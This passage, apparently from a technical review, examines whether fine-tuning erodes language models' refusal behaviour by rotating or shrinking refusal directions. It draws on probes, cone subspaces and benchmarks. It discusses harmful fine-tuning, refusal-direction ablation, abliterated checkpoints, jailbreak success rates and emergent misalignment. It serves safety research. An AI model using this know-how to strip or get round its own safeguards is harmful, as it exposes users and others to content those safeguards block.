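| | APIGen-FC | 0.98 | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| | Vikhr-Instruct | 0.98 | 2.4% | −6.2 |
| | Abliterated | 1.00 | 3.4% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-FC | 0.71 | 0.1% | −18.5 |
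| | DynaGuard | 0.92 | 1.3% | −0.5 |
| | Sushi-Coder | 0.97 | 1.9% | 13.5 |
| | hh_harmful | 0.98 | 0.2% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | hh_harmful | 0.21 | 5.5% | −3.3 |
| | Uncensored | 0.77 | 0.3% | −3.8 |
| | Nemotron-Guard | 0.94 | 0.0% | −11.9 |
| | LeetCoder | 0.95 | 0.2% | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Abliterated | 0.57 | 4.1% | 6.4 |
| | CodeForged | 0.98 | 9.3% | 4.1 |
| | ReAligned | 0.98 | 0.9% | −1.6 |
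| | Jailbreak | 1.00 | 0.0% | 0.3 |

The paper finds a weak association between the cosine and degradation. The Spearman rank correlation is about −0.45 for the eight Llama 1B checkpoints and no stronger than −0.3 for all 20, where −1 would mean that a lower cosine always went with more degradation. The paper measures degradation as the average change in four scores (safety, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability), so a model that refuses as reliably as before but has forgotten a lot of general knowledge counts as degraded. The paper cites DynaGuard as a checkpoint that degraded with a cosine near 1, but DynaGuard's safety score rose slightly, and over-refusal accounted for the largest part of its decline.

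With the safety losses in the table instead, the correlation for the Llama 1B checkpoints is −0.83. This is weaker evidence for rotation than it looks, because it depends heavily on the three checkpoints with the lowest cosines, which probably don't descend from the chat model. One is Llama-3.2-1B before instruction tuning. The other two differ from the chat model's weights by 18.3%, exactly as much as the untuned model does, so their makers probably started from the untuned model. Their cosines would then compare models with separate training histories rather than the same model before and after fine-tuning.

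The hh_harmful checkpoint of Llama 8B may have the same problem, since its weight distance is 5.5% and no other checkpoint in that group exceeds 0.3%. Without these four, the correlation between cosine and safety loss is 0.02 across the remaining 16. The lowest cosine among those 16 is 0.57, from a model whose maker deliberately removed its refusal direction.

The untuned model's cosine of 0.40 is well above chance. This fits with Arditi and colleagues' finding that models already represent something like the refusal direction before chat training. In such models, activations on harmful prompts aligned with the later chat model's refusal direction much more than activations on harmless prompts did.

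The safety scores are noisy, so a correlation of 0.02 doesn't rule out a relationship. Three language models judged each answer, choosing between two labels, and the majority label was used. On answers from patched versions of the models being tested, pooled over all 15 benchmarks, the three judges agreed unanimously only 22.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. The labels for direct harmful requests are probably more reliable than this, since a separate AI judge agreed with the majority on 79% of a sample of HarmBench answers. Still, noise pulls any correlation towards zero, and differences of two or three points in the table mean little.

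### Safety loss with a cosine near 1

Two coding models provide the clearest evidence against rotation as a general explanation. Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points of safety with a cosine of 0.97, and LeetCoder lost 13.3 with a cosine of 0.95. For comparison, *RAS* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.94 between directions from different prompt sets in a Llama model, with no fine-tuning in between.

At the measured layer, both coding models also kept 95% of the original separation between harmful and harmless prompts, so shrinkage there doesn't explain their safety loss either. LeetCoder's refusal rate on harmless prompts was also 9 points lower than the chat model's, which would make sense if a common shift or a bypass had lowered refusal for both kinds of prompt. Sushi-Coder's rate on harmless prompts was 9 points higher than the chat model's, even though it answered more of the harmful ones.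 It also lost 17 points of general ability, so part of its safety loss may be general damage.

A model's refusal direction can also change substantially while the model becomes more inclined to refuse. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, trained to use software tools, has a cosine of only 0.71, but it gained 18.5 points of safety. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts also rose by about 30 points.

So rotation at a middle layer seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of safety. LeetCoder's direction could still have rotated a lot in the second half of the network, since its cosine comes from layer 16 of 32 and *Anchoring Refusal Direction* found that drift in Llama models tends to grow with depth.

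Measuring the direction at one fixed layer can miss much of what fine-tuning changed, as the Jailbreak checkpoint shows. Its maker trained only layers 48 to 63, and the researchers measured the direction at layer 28, so the cosine had to be 1.00 whatever the training did to refusal. For several other checkpoints, choosing a different layer or averaging over more of the final tokens changed the cosine by about 0.5, which is larger than most of the differences in the table. The safest reading of a cosine near 1 is that the damage is somewhere other than the measured layer and token, with little indication of what the damage is.

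*Safety Direction Adapter* found that the overlap between fine-tuning's weight changes and the original refusal direction was close to the 0.022 expected of a random direction in its 1B and 1.7B models. Lee and colleagues, who trained on small numbers of harmful examples, found 2.1 to 2.5 times as much change along the refusal direction as along a random one. The difference in training data may explain the disagreement. Even 2.5 times a random direction's share is a small part of an update spread over thousands of dimensions. A low overlap also does not rule out rotation, because an update can rotate the direction by adding a component perpendicular to it.

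### Harmful data and narrow training

Most of the fine-tuning discussed so far used ordinary data, but *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) covers harmful fine-tuning for code generation. Across five models, the probability of opening an answer with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. Directions related to harmfulness rotated by 54.4° on average (a cosine similarity of 0.58).

The researchers then trained with a defence called SAFEHOLD, which preserves the original model's preferences between responses and reinforces refusals. It recovered 63% to 83% of the lost refusal probability, and the average rotation fell to 20.4°, a cosine of 0.94. SAFEHOLD reduced the rotation by targeting responses, whereas ProCon improved refusal by constraining activations. The correlation between rotation and lost refusal can therefore arise when an experimenter intervenes on either one, and it may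 partly reflect how far fine-tuning has moved the model overall.

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can also make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction from the original model raised the MASK score to 74.6% or 79.4%, depending on the method, and reduced misaligned answers to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction.

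That conclusion doesn't follow, because steering shows only that later layers still respond to the original direction, as they also did in the rotation example. Measuring the cosine similarity between the old and new honesty directions would test the claim, but the result might not carry over to refusal.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines refusal more directly. It compares the main directions of activation change for three kinds of text: insecure code, toxic answers and refusals of toxic requests. It doesn't compare a refusal direction before and after fine-tuning. The component that insecure code shared most strongly with toxic answers was also the most nearly opposite to refusals. The researchers infer that training on insecure code would weaken refusal. However, the components come from a singular value decomposition, where the sign of each vector is arbitrary unless the analysis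 fixes it, so the opposite direction may be weaker evidence than it seems.

### Training objectives and reasoning models

A low cosine need not mean that refusal has gone, because models can learn to refuse along different directions. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse: imitation of example answers, imitation of answers with written reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The models had no prior safety training, so the experiment shows how refusal directions form rather than how fine-tuning changes an existing one.

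In all three models, each method produced a different direction. The directions from plain imitation and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning, though in Gemma the cosine similarity between them fell from 0.8 to 0.72 over the later layers. All nine trained models gave fewer harmful answers on StrongREJECT than their starting points, so the directions differed even as refusal improved. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since ORPO needed paired answers and used 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. The directions in the trained Qwen models also varied with the choice of prompts. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, directions from the same model had a cosine similarity of only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early-to-middle layers.

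A single cosine similarity may be even less informative for models that reason before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested the removal of a single refusal direction in four such models. Harmful compliance increased in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and the models typically lost 5% to 30% of their performance on harmless reasoning tasks. If refusal is that closely tied to reasoning ability, fine-tuning for reasoning could rotate the measured direction for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

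A direct check is to test whether the new direction still controls refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines the cosine with such a test after each round of training. The researchers remove the checkpoint's own refusal direction from its activations and calculate

1 − refusal rate after removal / refusal rate before removal.

If removal cuts the refusal rate from 80% to 8%, the score is 0.9. In a checkpoint with a low cosine and a score that high, the refusal direction has moved but still controls refusal. Like the original selection tests, this test is unreliable in a model that has almost stopped refusing.

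## Shrinkage: weaker signal along the original direction

Fine-tuning can make harmful prompts project less strongly onto the refusal direction even if the direction itself doesn't change. Some evidence suggests that the size of this projection matters for refusal. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) took harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused and measured how far each activation had to move against the refusal direction before the model answered. Prompts with larger projections needed larger moves. The threshold model predicts this too, because in that model the move needed is the projection minus the level at which refusal starts. So a prompt with a large projection can lose some of it and still be refused.

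### Tracing the projection through the layers

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the projection is one too. For the vector x(L) that enters layer L,

u · x(L) = u · x(0) + the sum, over all earlier layers, of (u · attention output + u · MLP output)

where x(0) is the token's starting vector. Each term is the amount that one part of one layer writes along the direction. If the projection falls from 10 to 7, the terms must add up to 3 less than before, and comparing them between the two models shows where the loss occurred.

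A layer can write less because its weights have changed or because it receives a weaker input. Attention and the MLP both end by multiplying some input vector h by an output matrix W. With subscript 1 for the original model and 2 for the fine-tuned one, the loss splits into two parts:

u · W₁h₁ − u · W₂h₂ = u · (W₁ − W₂)h₂ + u · W₁(h₁ − h₂)

The first term on the right comes from the changed matrix and the second from the changed input. Suppose the write falls from 8 to 6, and passing the fine-tuned model's inputs through the original matrix would give 6.1. The matrix then accounts for 0.1 of the drop and the inputs for 1.9.

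### A medical fine-tune of Llama 2

Chhabra and colleagues made this comparison between Llama-2-7B-Chat and a public medical fine-tune of it, using 200 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 200 harmless ones from Alpaca. They looked at layer 13, where the selection procedure finds the fine-tuned model's refusal direction. At the last prompt token, they measured d′, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts relative to the spread within each class. They did this along the original refusal direction, the newly selected one, and a fresh difference in means tested on held-out prompts.

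Along all three directions, d′ was lower in the fine-tuned model, so rotation alone is an unlikely explanation. If the signal had rotated from the original direction to the new one, separation along the new one should have risen. If it had rotated anywhere else at that layer and token, the fresh difference in means should have captured it.

Layer 13 also wrote roughly a quarter less along each refusal direction when the prompt was harmful. Chhabra and colleagues measured each direction at the token where the selection procedure had found it. Almost none of the loss came from changes to the layer's output matrices. They conclude that the loss starts in earlier layers, which pass a weaker signal to layer 13.

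That is probably right, but the calculation doesn't quite establish it. The input to attention's output matrix depends on the same layer's query, key and value matrices, and the input to the MLP's output matrix depends on the MLP's earlier matrices. The calculation would count changes to any of these earlier matrices as changes in the input. A stricter test would be to feed the fine-tuned model's residual stream into the entire original layer 13 and measure the write again.

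Neither measure alone shows that the gap between harmful and harmless prompts has shrunk. d′ also falls when projections become more spread out, and the write is averaged over harmful prompts only, so a shift common to both kinds of prompt could lower it. Together the two results are more convincing, because a common shift alone would leave d′ unchanged and a wider spread alone would leave the average write unchanged. A common shift combined with a wider spread could still produce both results, and measuring the write on harmless prompts as well would help rule that out.

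The more important limitation is that this model had not stopped refusing. Its ASR on 100 AdvBench prompts was 0% with ordinary decoding. Its weaknesses appeared elsewhere:

| Test of the medical fine-tune | ASR |
|---|---|
| Direct AdvBench requests | 0% |
| GPTFuzz (automatically mutated jailbreak templates) | 8.8% |
| Manipulated decoding settings, no chat template | 18.4% |
| TAP (another model rewrites the request repeatedly) | 22.0% |
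| Harmful medical requests | 28.8% |
| GCG (an optimised suffix added to the request) | 31.0% |

The paper gives no matching figures for the original chat model, so the table shows how vulnerable the fine-tuned model is but not how much of that came from fine-tuning.

A model can thus lose a quarter of the write at one layer and still refuse every prompt of the kind used to measure it. In the two-dimensional example, harmful prompts project to 10 and the model refuses above 5. If fine-tuning cut the projection by a quarter, to 7.5, the model would still refuse, but its margin would halve from 5 to 2.5. A jailbreak that lowers the projection by 4 would fail against the original model, where the projection would still be 6, but succeed against the fine-tuned one, where it would drop to 3.5. Moderate shrinkage could therefore explain why some fine-tuned models resist direct requests much better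 than jailbreaks, as Llama 2 did in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*.

*RefusalGuard* reports a drop in projection that came with a loss of refusal. But the measure is unsigned and taken only on harmful prompts, so the drop could reflect either shrinkage or a common shift.

### A frozen probe after 100 harmful examples

Lee and colleagues also examined the activations of their six fine-tuned models, which had almost entirely stopped refusing. They trained a linear probe on the original model's last-token activations for 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, all from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of an activation's entries with a threshold. They then froze the probe and applied it to each fine-tuned model's activations on the same prompts. Four depths, six models and three training runs per model gave 72 results.

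The probe is trained only to separate harmful from harmless prompts, so the direction defined by its weights may not be the refusal direction. The frozen probe still tests whether a signal along a fixed direction survives fine-tuning.

The frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, so it still tended to score harmful prompts above harmless ones. But in 49 of the 72 results, its threshold classified at most 60% of the prompts correctly, when guessing would get 50%.

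Both can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three harmful prompts score 8, 6 and 3, and three harmless ones score 4, 1 and 0. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a threshold of 5, the probe classifies five of the six prompts correctly. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 7, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but all six scores are now below 5, so the probe classifies every prompt as harmless and is right about only three.

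That is a common shift, and Lee and colleagues interpret their results this way. The threshold was least accurate where the average score had moved furthest (Spearman correlation of −0.80).

Shrinkage can also produce this pattern. If fine-tuning halves every score instead, the order stays the same, the AUROC stays at 0.89, and all six scores are below 5. The average score also falls, from 3.7 to 1.8. The reported correlation is therefore consistent with both a common shift and shrinkage. Reporting separate averages for harmful and harmless prompts would distinguish them, because a common shift leaves the gap between the two averages unchanged, while shrinkage narrows it.

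In some models, the harmful prompts evidently dropped below the old threshold, to the side where the harmless ones used to be. In a second evaluation, with 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the threshold's accuracy fell as low as 0.33 in Tulu-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, which is the score a classifier would get by calling every prompt harmless.

Lee and colleagues then kept the probe's weights and moved only its threshold, placing it so that about 5% of a calibration set of harmless prompts would score above it. Accuracy across four models ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new threshold improved eight of 12 results and worsened the other four. They also tried this on a Llama model fine-tuned on harmless data, where it lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points at all four depths. This suggests that LoRA training doesn't always displace the scores, but the control covers only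 one fine-tuned model.

A new threshold can restore accuracy after shrinkage too, so its success isn't evidence for a common shift over shrinkage either. In the halved example, the harmless scores are 2, 0.5 and 0, and the harmful scores are 4, 3 and 1.5. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 2.5 restores the original five correct answers out of six.

Separation also appears to have weakened. The main test reused the prompts on which Lee and colleagues had trained the probe, which tends to inflate its AUROC. On new prompts, the frozen probe reached 0.824 to 0.942 in the fine-tuned Llama models, compared with 0.958 to 0.973 for probes tested on held-out prompts in the original Llama model.

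These figures can be converted to the measure that Chhabra and colleagues use. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread,

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The original model's d′ would then be about 2.4 to 2.7, and the fine-tuned models' about 1.3 to 2.2. This is a rough comparison, partly because the two sets of prompts differ. Some of the drop could also come from rotation, since a frozen probe loses separation when the signal turns away from it.

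### Harmful prompts stand out before safety training

Lee and colleagues tested whether an AUROC above 0.9 in a model that no longer refuses is evidence that much of its safety training has survived. They trained and tested new probes in the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B, which have had neither chat training nor safety training. They used the same prompts and chat template as for the safety-trained versions.

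The safety-trained models reached an AUROC of 0.946 to 0.976, only 0.026 to 0.043 above their base versions at each depth, so fine-tuning could erase everything that safety training added and still leave harmful prompts easy to recognise. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts scored 0.834 to 0.846, so wording accounts for much of the separation. The frozen probes still scored higher than this classifier in 67 of 72 results.

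The pattern holds in a much larger set of models. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat versions. Chat and safety training didn't systematically improve a probe's ability to recognise harmful prompts. The researchers also converted the residual stream to token scores before and after each layer's attention and MLP outputs, and compared refusal tokens with compliance tokens. In all 18 chat models, the MLPs raised refusal scores on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, more than they did in the base model. The median share of this positive contribution from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% in the base models to 64% in the chat models.

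If safety training mainly strengthens the step from recognising harm to refusing, a probe for harm is a poor measure of what fine-tuning has removed. The loss of write along the refusal direction that Chhabra and colleagues found is a better measure, because they chose their directions for their effect on refusal. But they measured it at layer 13 of 32, and much of the MLPs' contribution in Weng and colleagues' chat models came from much later layers.

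A probe trained on a base model can still work on its chat version. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

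By the cosine rule, rotation alone would have left 82% to 86% of the successor's class separation along the old probe in the reasoning models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in OR-Bench, another over-refusal benchmark, so they partly detect alarming wording.

A new probe trained after fine-tuning reveals even less about the original direction, because it can use any direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, three models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful coding requests after training on 300 harmful examples. New probes in their late layers still separated the two kinds of request with an AUROC above 0.97. The researchers rightly conclude only that information about harm can still be decoded, not that the original safety mechanism is intact.

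### Harmfulness and compliance after harmless fine-tuning

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure recognition and compliance separately in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their harmfulness direction is the mean activation on harmless prompts minus the mean on harmful ones, at the last prompt token. This reverses the usual sign, so a higher score means a prompt looks more harmless. For the compliance direction, they paired each harmful prompt with a harmful answer and a refusal, averaged the activations over each response's tokens, and subtracted the mean for refusals from the mean for harmful answers. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in the middle layers.

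After harmless fine-tuning, the researchers projected activations on harmful prompts from the DirectHarm4 benchmark onto both directions. From the middle layers onward, the harmfulness score rose slightly but stayed near zero, while the compliance score rose considerably more. The paper plots these scores without giving their values. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 from 12.75% to 23.75%, and fine-tuning on Dolly, another set of everyday instructions, raised it to 79%.

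Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model recognises harm as well as before but has become more compliant overall. They base the first claim on a two-dimensional plot in which harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters both before and after fine-tuning. The base-model results suggest that such clusters would appear even if no safety training remained.

An overall rise in compliance would shift harmful and harmless prompts together along the compliance direction. But the projections cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show whether harmless prompts moved as well. If harmless prompts stayed where they were, the gap between the two groups along that direction also changed.

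There is better evidence that the compliance direction matters. Zhang and colleagues scored each harmless training example by how much further its answer lay along this direction than the original model's response, whose position they approximated from the last prompt token. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, the 1,000 lowest-scoring, or 1,000 chosen at random.

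| Training examples | ASR after Alpaca | ASR after Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.75% | 12.75% |
| 1,000 lowest scores | 1.50% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.75% | 37.00% |
| 1,000 highest scores | 63.75% | 91.00% |

These differences are large for data without openly harmful content, and they suggest that movement along the compliance direction is connected to the loss of safety. But the direction may partly track other features of the data. In Dolly, the highest-scoring examples had much longer answers and included more brainstorming and open-ended questions. The very low ASRs could also come from a model that refuses more requests of all kinds, which the paper's safety tables would not show.

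### Smaller gap, shift or recognisable topic

The medical fine-tune is the best evidence for a smaller gap, because separation fell along every direction tested and the layer added less along the original one. That model still refused direct harmful requests, so the result is better evidence that shrinkage weakens resistance to attack than that it eliminates refusal. Lee and colleagues' results on new prompts suggest some loss of separation in models that had stopped refusing, but that loss could come from rotation rather than shrinkage.

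The failed thresholds and the higher compliance scores show harmful prompts moving towards the side where the model answers. A common shift could plausibly explain both, but proving it would require the matching averages for harmless prompts.

The high AUROCs, the newly trained probes and the separate clusters show only that harmful topics remain recognisable. They are weak evidence that a refusal signal has survived, because base models separate the same kinds of prompt almost as well.

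## When refusal occupies several directions

A single cosine can be misleading if a model's refusal depends on more than one direction. Suppose later layers add up the projections on two perpendicular directions, a and b, and the model refuses when the sum exceeds 6. In the original model, harmless prompts are at zero on both, and harmful prompts are at 10 along a and 2 along b. If fine-tuning moves the harmful prompts to 2 along a and 10 along b, the sum is still 12 and the model still refuses them, even though the cosine between the old and new differences in means is only 0.38.

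A cosine near 1 can be just as misleading. If fine-tuning removes only the signal on b, harmful prompts are left at 10 on a and 0 on b. The cosine is 0.98, and the model still refuses plain harmful requests. But if a jailbreak halves the projection on a, the original model refuses because 5 + 2 is above 6, while the fine-tuned model answers because its total is only 5.

### Subspaces and refusal cones

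A subspace contains every vector that one can make by adding multiples of a few basis directions. With two basis directions it is a plane. It also contains the opposite of every vector in it, so much of a "refusal subspace" would point away from refusal. A cone avoids this by allowing only positive multiples:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λ at least 0

where b₁ to bₖ are perpendicular unit vectors. For k = 2, the cone is a quarter of the plane.

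Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for cones in which every direction controls refusal, both when added and when removed. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The directions controlled refusal less reliably as the number of dimensions grew. This decline was smaller in larger Qwen models, plausibly because a wider residual stream (5,120 numbers in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B one) has more room for perpendicular directions.

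The researchers found these cones by optimisation, so the result shows that many directions can control refusal, but it is weaker evidence of how many the model relies on for an ordinary prompt. They also found that perpendicular directions need not be independent. Removing one weakened the other in later layers, so fine-tuning damage to one direction could show up as shrinkage along another.

### How many directions?

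Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks and analysed how its activations shifted. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones responded to features such as hypothetical framing and role-play, and one of them mattered only for refusing a particular family of jailbreaks. This resembles the example of a and b, and may help explain why fine-tuned models often lose more resistance to jailbreaks than to direct requests. With supervised training, the shift was effectively one-dimensional in the first ten layers and had the most dimensions around layer 20.

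Model size may matter too. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that one direction accounted for much of the refusal in the 1.7B and 4B Qwen3 models, but not in the 8B or 14B models. With one direction removed, the 4B model gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts, while the 8B model did so for at most 23%, whichever of four methods was used to find the direction.

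Size alone can't explain the difference, because Arditi and colleagues found a working direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models reason at length before they answer, which could matter as much as their size. The extra directions are also hard to interpret. In the 8B model, adding the third, fourth or fifth to activations on harmless prompts produced little or no refusal, so these directions may support refusal without triggering it.

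*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence to the contrary. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one direction was enough both to induce and to suppress safety refusals, and using up to five brought little improvement. Several different single directions worked about equally well, so one direction can be enough even when it isn't the only one. Refusals that followed an instruction to refuse everything were more complex, and five dimensions didn't capture them.

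Two refusal directions can have a low cosine and still do much the same thing. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. Typical cosines between them were 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect on refusal rates. They differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Because these directions all came from one unchanged model, a cosine of 0.5 between the directions found before and after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the new one has stopped working.

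Training can also change how many dimensions the refusal signal occupies. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links the concentrated refusal signal in a 1B OLMo-2 model to training examples whose refusals open in the same few ways. More varied openings could spread the signal over more dimensions.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* studies Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B models that had already learned to refuse. The researchers trained them on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, mixing 500 safety examples into each round. They then measured the refusal direction again in each trained model and removed it, but Llama largely continued to refuse. Its refusal may have spread to other directions, or moved away from the fixed layer and token where the researchers measured it.

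In Mistral, training on example refusals rotated the direction more than training the model to match its original outputs on the same examples, but it also lowered ASR much further, by 51.1 points compared with 5.4. However, it increased refusals on a set of difficult harmless prompts by 53.4 points, compared with 5.1 for matching the outputs.

### Measuring changes in a subspace

*RefusalGuard* tracks rotation and shrinkage at the same checkpoints, using several directions instead of one. The researchers take k basis directions from the original model at a given layer and make them the columns of a matrix B₀. For a harmful prompt with activation h, the k projections are

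z = B₀ᵀh

and their combined length |z| measures how strongly the activation carries the original subspace. With two projections of 6 and 8, |z| is 10.

Alignment is the cosine between the whole activation and the part of it inside the subspace. It simplifies to

alignment = |z| / |h|

so an activation with a total length of 12.5 and a |z| of 10 has an alignment of 0.8.

To measure rotation, the researchers estimate a new basis Bₜ at checkpoint t and calculate

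drift = 1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖*

The entries of B₀ᵀBₜ are the cosines between the old and new basis vectors. The nuclear norm, ‖·‖*, is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which here are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces (*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, 2026). An angle near 0° means the subspaces nearly share a direction, and one near 90° means a direction in one is almost absent from the other. Drift is therefore 1 minus the average of these cosines.

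For a small case with k = 2, let the original subspace be the plane of the first two axes in three dimensions. Fine-tuning leaves the first axis alone and tilts the second by 60° towards the third. Then

B₀ᵀBₜ = [1, 0; 0, 0.5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so drift is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25.

If the two basis vectors had swapped places, each would have a cosine of 0 with its old counterpart, but both singular values would be 1 and drift would be 0 because the plane is the same. This is the main advantage of drift over a single cosine. Its disadvantage is that it would also be 0 if every basis vector reversed, even though the cone would then point away from refusal.

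The last measure, interference, concerns the training updates themselves. Let Δh be the change that the next training step would make to the activation on a harmful prompt, estimated from the gradient. Then

interference = |B₀B₀ᵀΔh| / |Δh|

Interference is the length of the part of the change that lies inside the original subspace, divided by the total length of the change. A change of 3 units inside and 4 outside has a total length of 5 and an interference of 0.6. The measure has no sign, so a change that strengthens refusal counts the same as one that weakens it.

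### A run with ten harmful examples

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten synthetic harmful examples. The table shows the measurements at successive checkpoints, with the projection relative to the original model.

| Checkpoint | Projection | Alignment | Drift | Interference | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
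| 200 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

The researchers label this run standard fine-tuning, but its final values are identical to those they report elsewhere for ReFT, which freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its activations. LoRA weakened safety more with the same number of examples, raising the attack success rate to between 69% and 75% on three benchmarks. In the paper's main figure, the internal measures move in the same directions for both techniques.

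Drift was greatest in the middle of the network, reaching a final value of 0.31 at layer 16 of 32, compared with 0.21 at layer 8 and 0.22 at layer 24. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, drift in Llama models tended to grow with depth instead, but that study used LoRA and harmless data.

In the original model, harmful prompts' projections were spread almost evenly over the cone's four directions, but after training the first direction's share rose from 26% to 46%. The researchers argue that this greater dependence on one direction makes refusal more brittle. The exact figures need some caution, though, because two other averages the paper gives for the trained model are inconsistent. It reports an average largest share of 0.53 and an average entropy (a measure of evenness) of 1.252, but with four shares, an average largest share of 0.53 limits the average entropy to about 1.21.

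The alignment of 0.91 in the original model is surprisingly high. It implies that about 83% (0.91²) of an activation's squared length lies in the refusal subspace, compared with about 0.1% for a random four-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Activations on any prompt encode much besides refusal, so the subspace may include a large component that harmful and harmless prompts share. Measuring the alignment on harmless prompts would test this, but the analysis covers only harmful ones.

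### Did the signal rotate or shrink?

Alignment is the projection, |z|, divided by the total length of the activations, |h|. Both |z| and alignment fell to about 68% to 69% of their starting values, so |h| hardly changed. Alignment therefore adds little to what the projection already shows.

The projection fell about as much as the average cosine between the old and new subspaces, which is 1 minus drift. At the five later checkpoints, the cosine was 0.93, 0.87, 0.81, 0.75 and 0.69, and the projection was 0.93, 0.85, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.68. If the refusal part of each activation had kept its length and turned with the subspace, its projection on the original subspace would have fallen by about as much as the cosine did. So rotation alone could account for nearly the whole drop.

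A direct test would project the fine-tuned activations onto the new subspace. That projection would stay near 1.00 if the signal had only rotated, and fall if it had shrunk. The paper reports only projections onto the original subspace, so the old signal may instead have shrunk while the new basis picked up something else that separates harmful prompts, such as their topic.

Drift is also an average, so very different changes can produce the same value. With k = 4, a drift of 0.31 could mean that all four directions turned by 46°, or that three turned by 23° and the fourth disappeared from the subspace completely. If one direction produces most of the refusal behaviour, as Pan and colleagues found, the effect on refusal would depend heavily on which direction was lost.

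Some of the drift may come from the search method rather than from fine-tuning. The search that Wollschläger and colleagues used starts from random vectors, so running a similar search twice on the same model could give two somewhat different cones. The value of 0.00 at checkpoint 0 doesn't measure this variation if it compares the original basis with itself. Repeating the search on the original model would give a baseline, much as split halves do for a single direction.

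### Correlation with the loss of refusal

The table is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that damage to the refusal geometry drives the loss of safety. All four internal measures rank the six checkpoints in the same order as ASR, but so does the checkpoint number. Anything that changed steadily during training would correlate just as well, whether or not it affected refusal.

The training method that gives the paper its name penalises edits inside the original subspace. Stronger penalties cut the final ASR from 41% to as little as 7%, but they both reduced drift and preserved the projection, so the results don't show which of the two mattered. The internal measurements also cover only training on the harmful examples. LoRA training on medical questions or general instructions raised ASR to between 33% and 40%, but the paper doesn't report whether the subspace drifted in those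 models.

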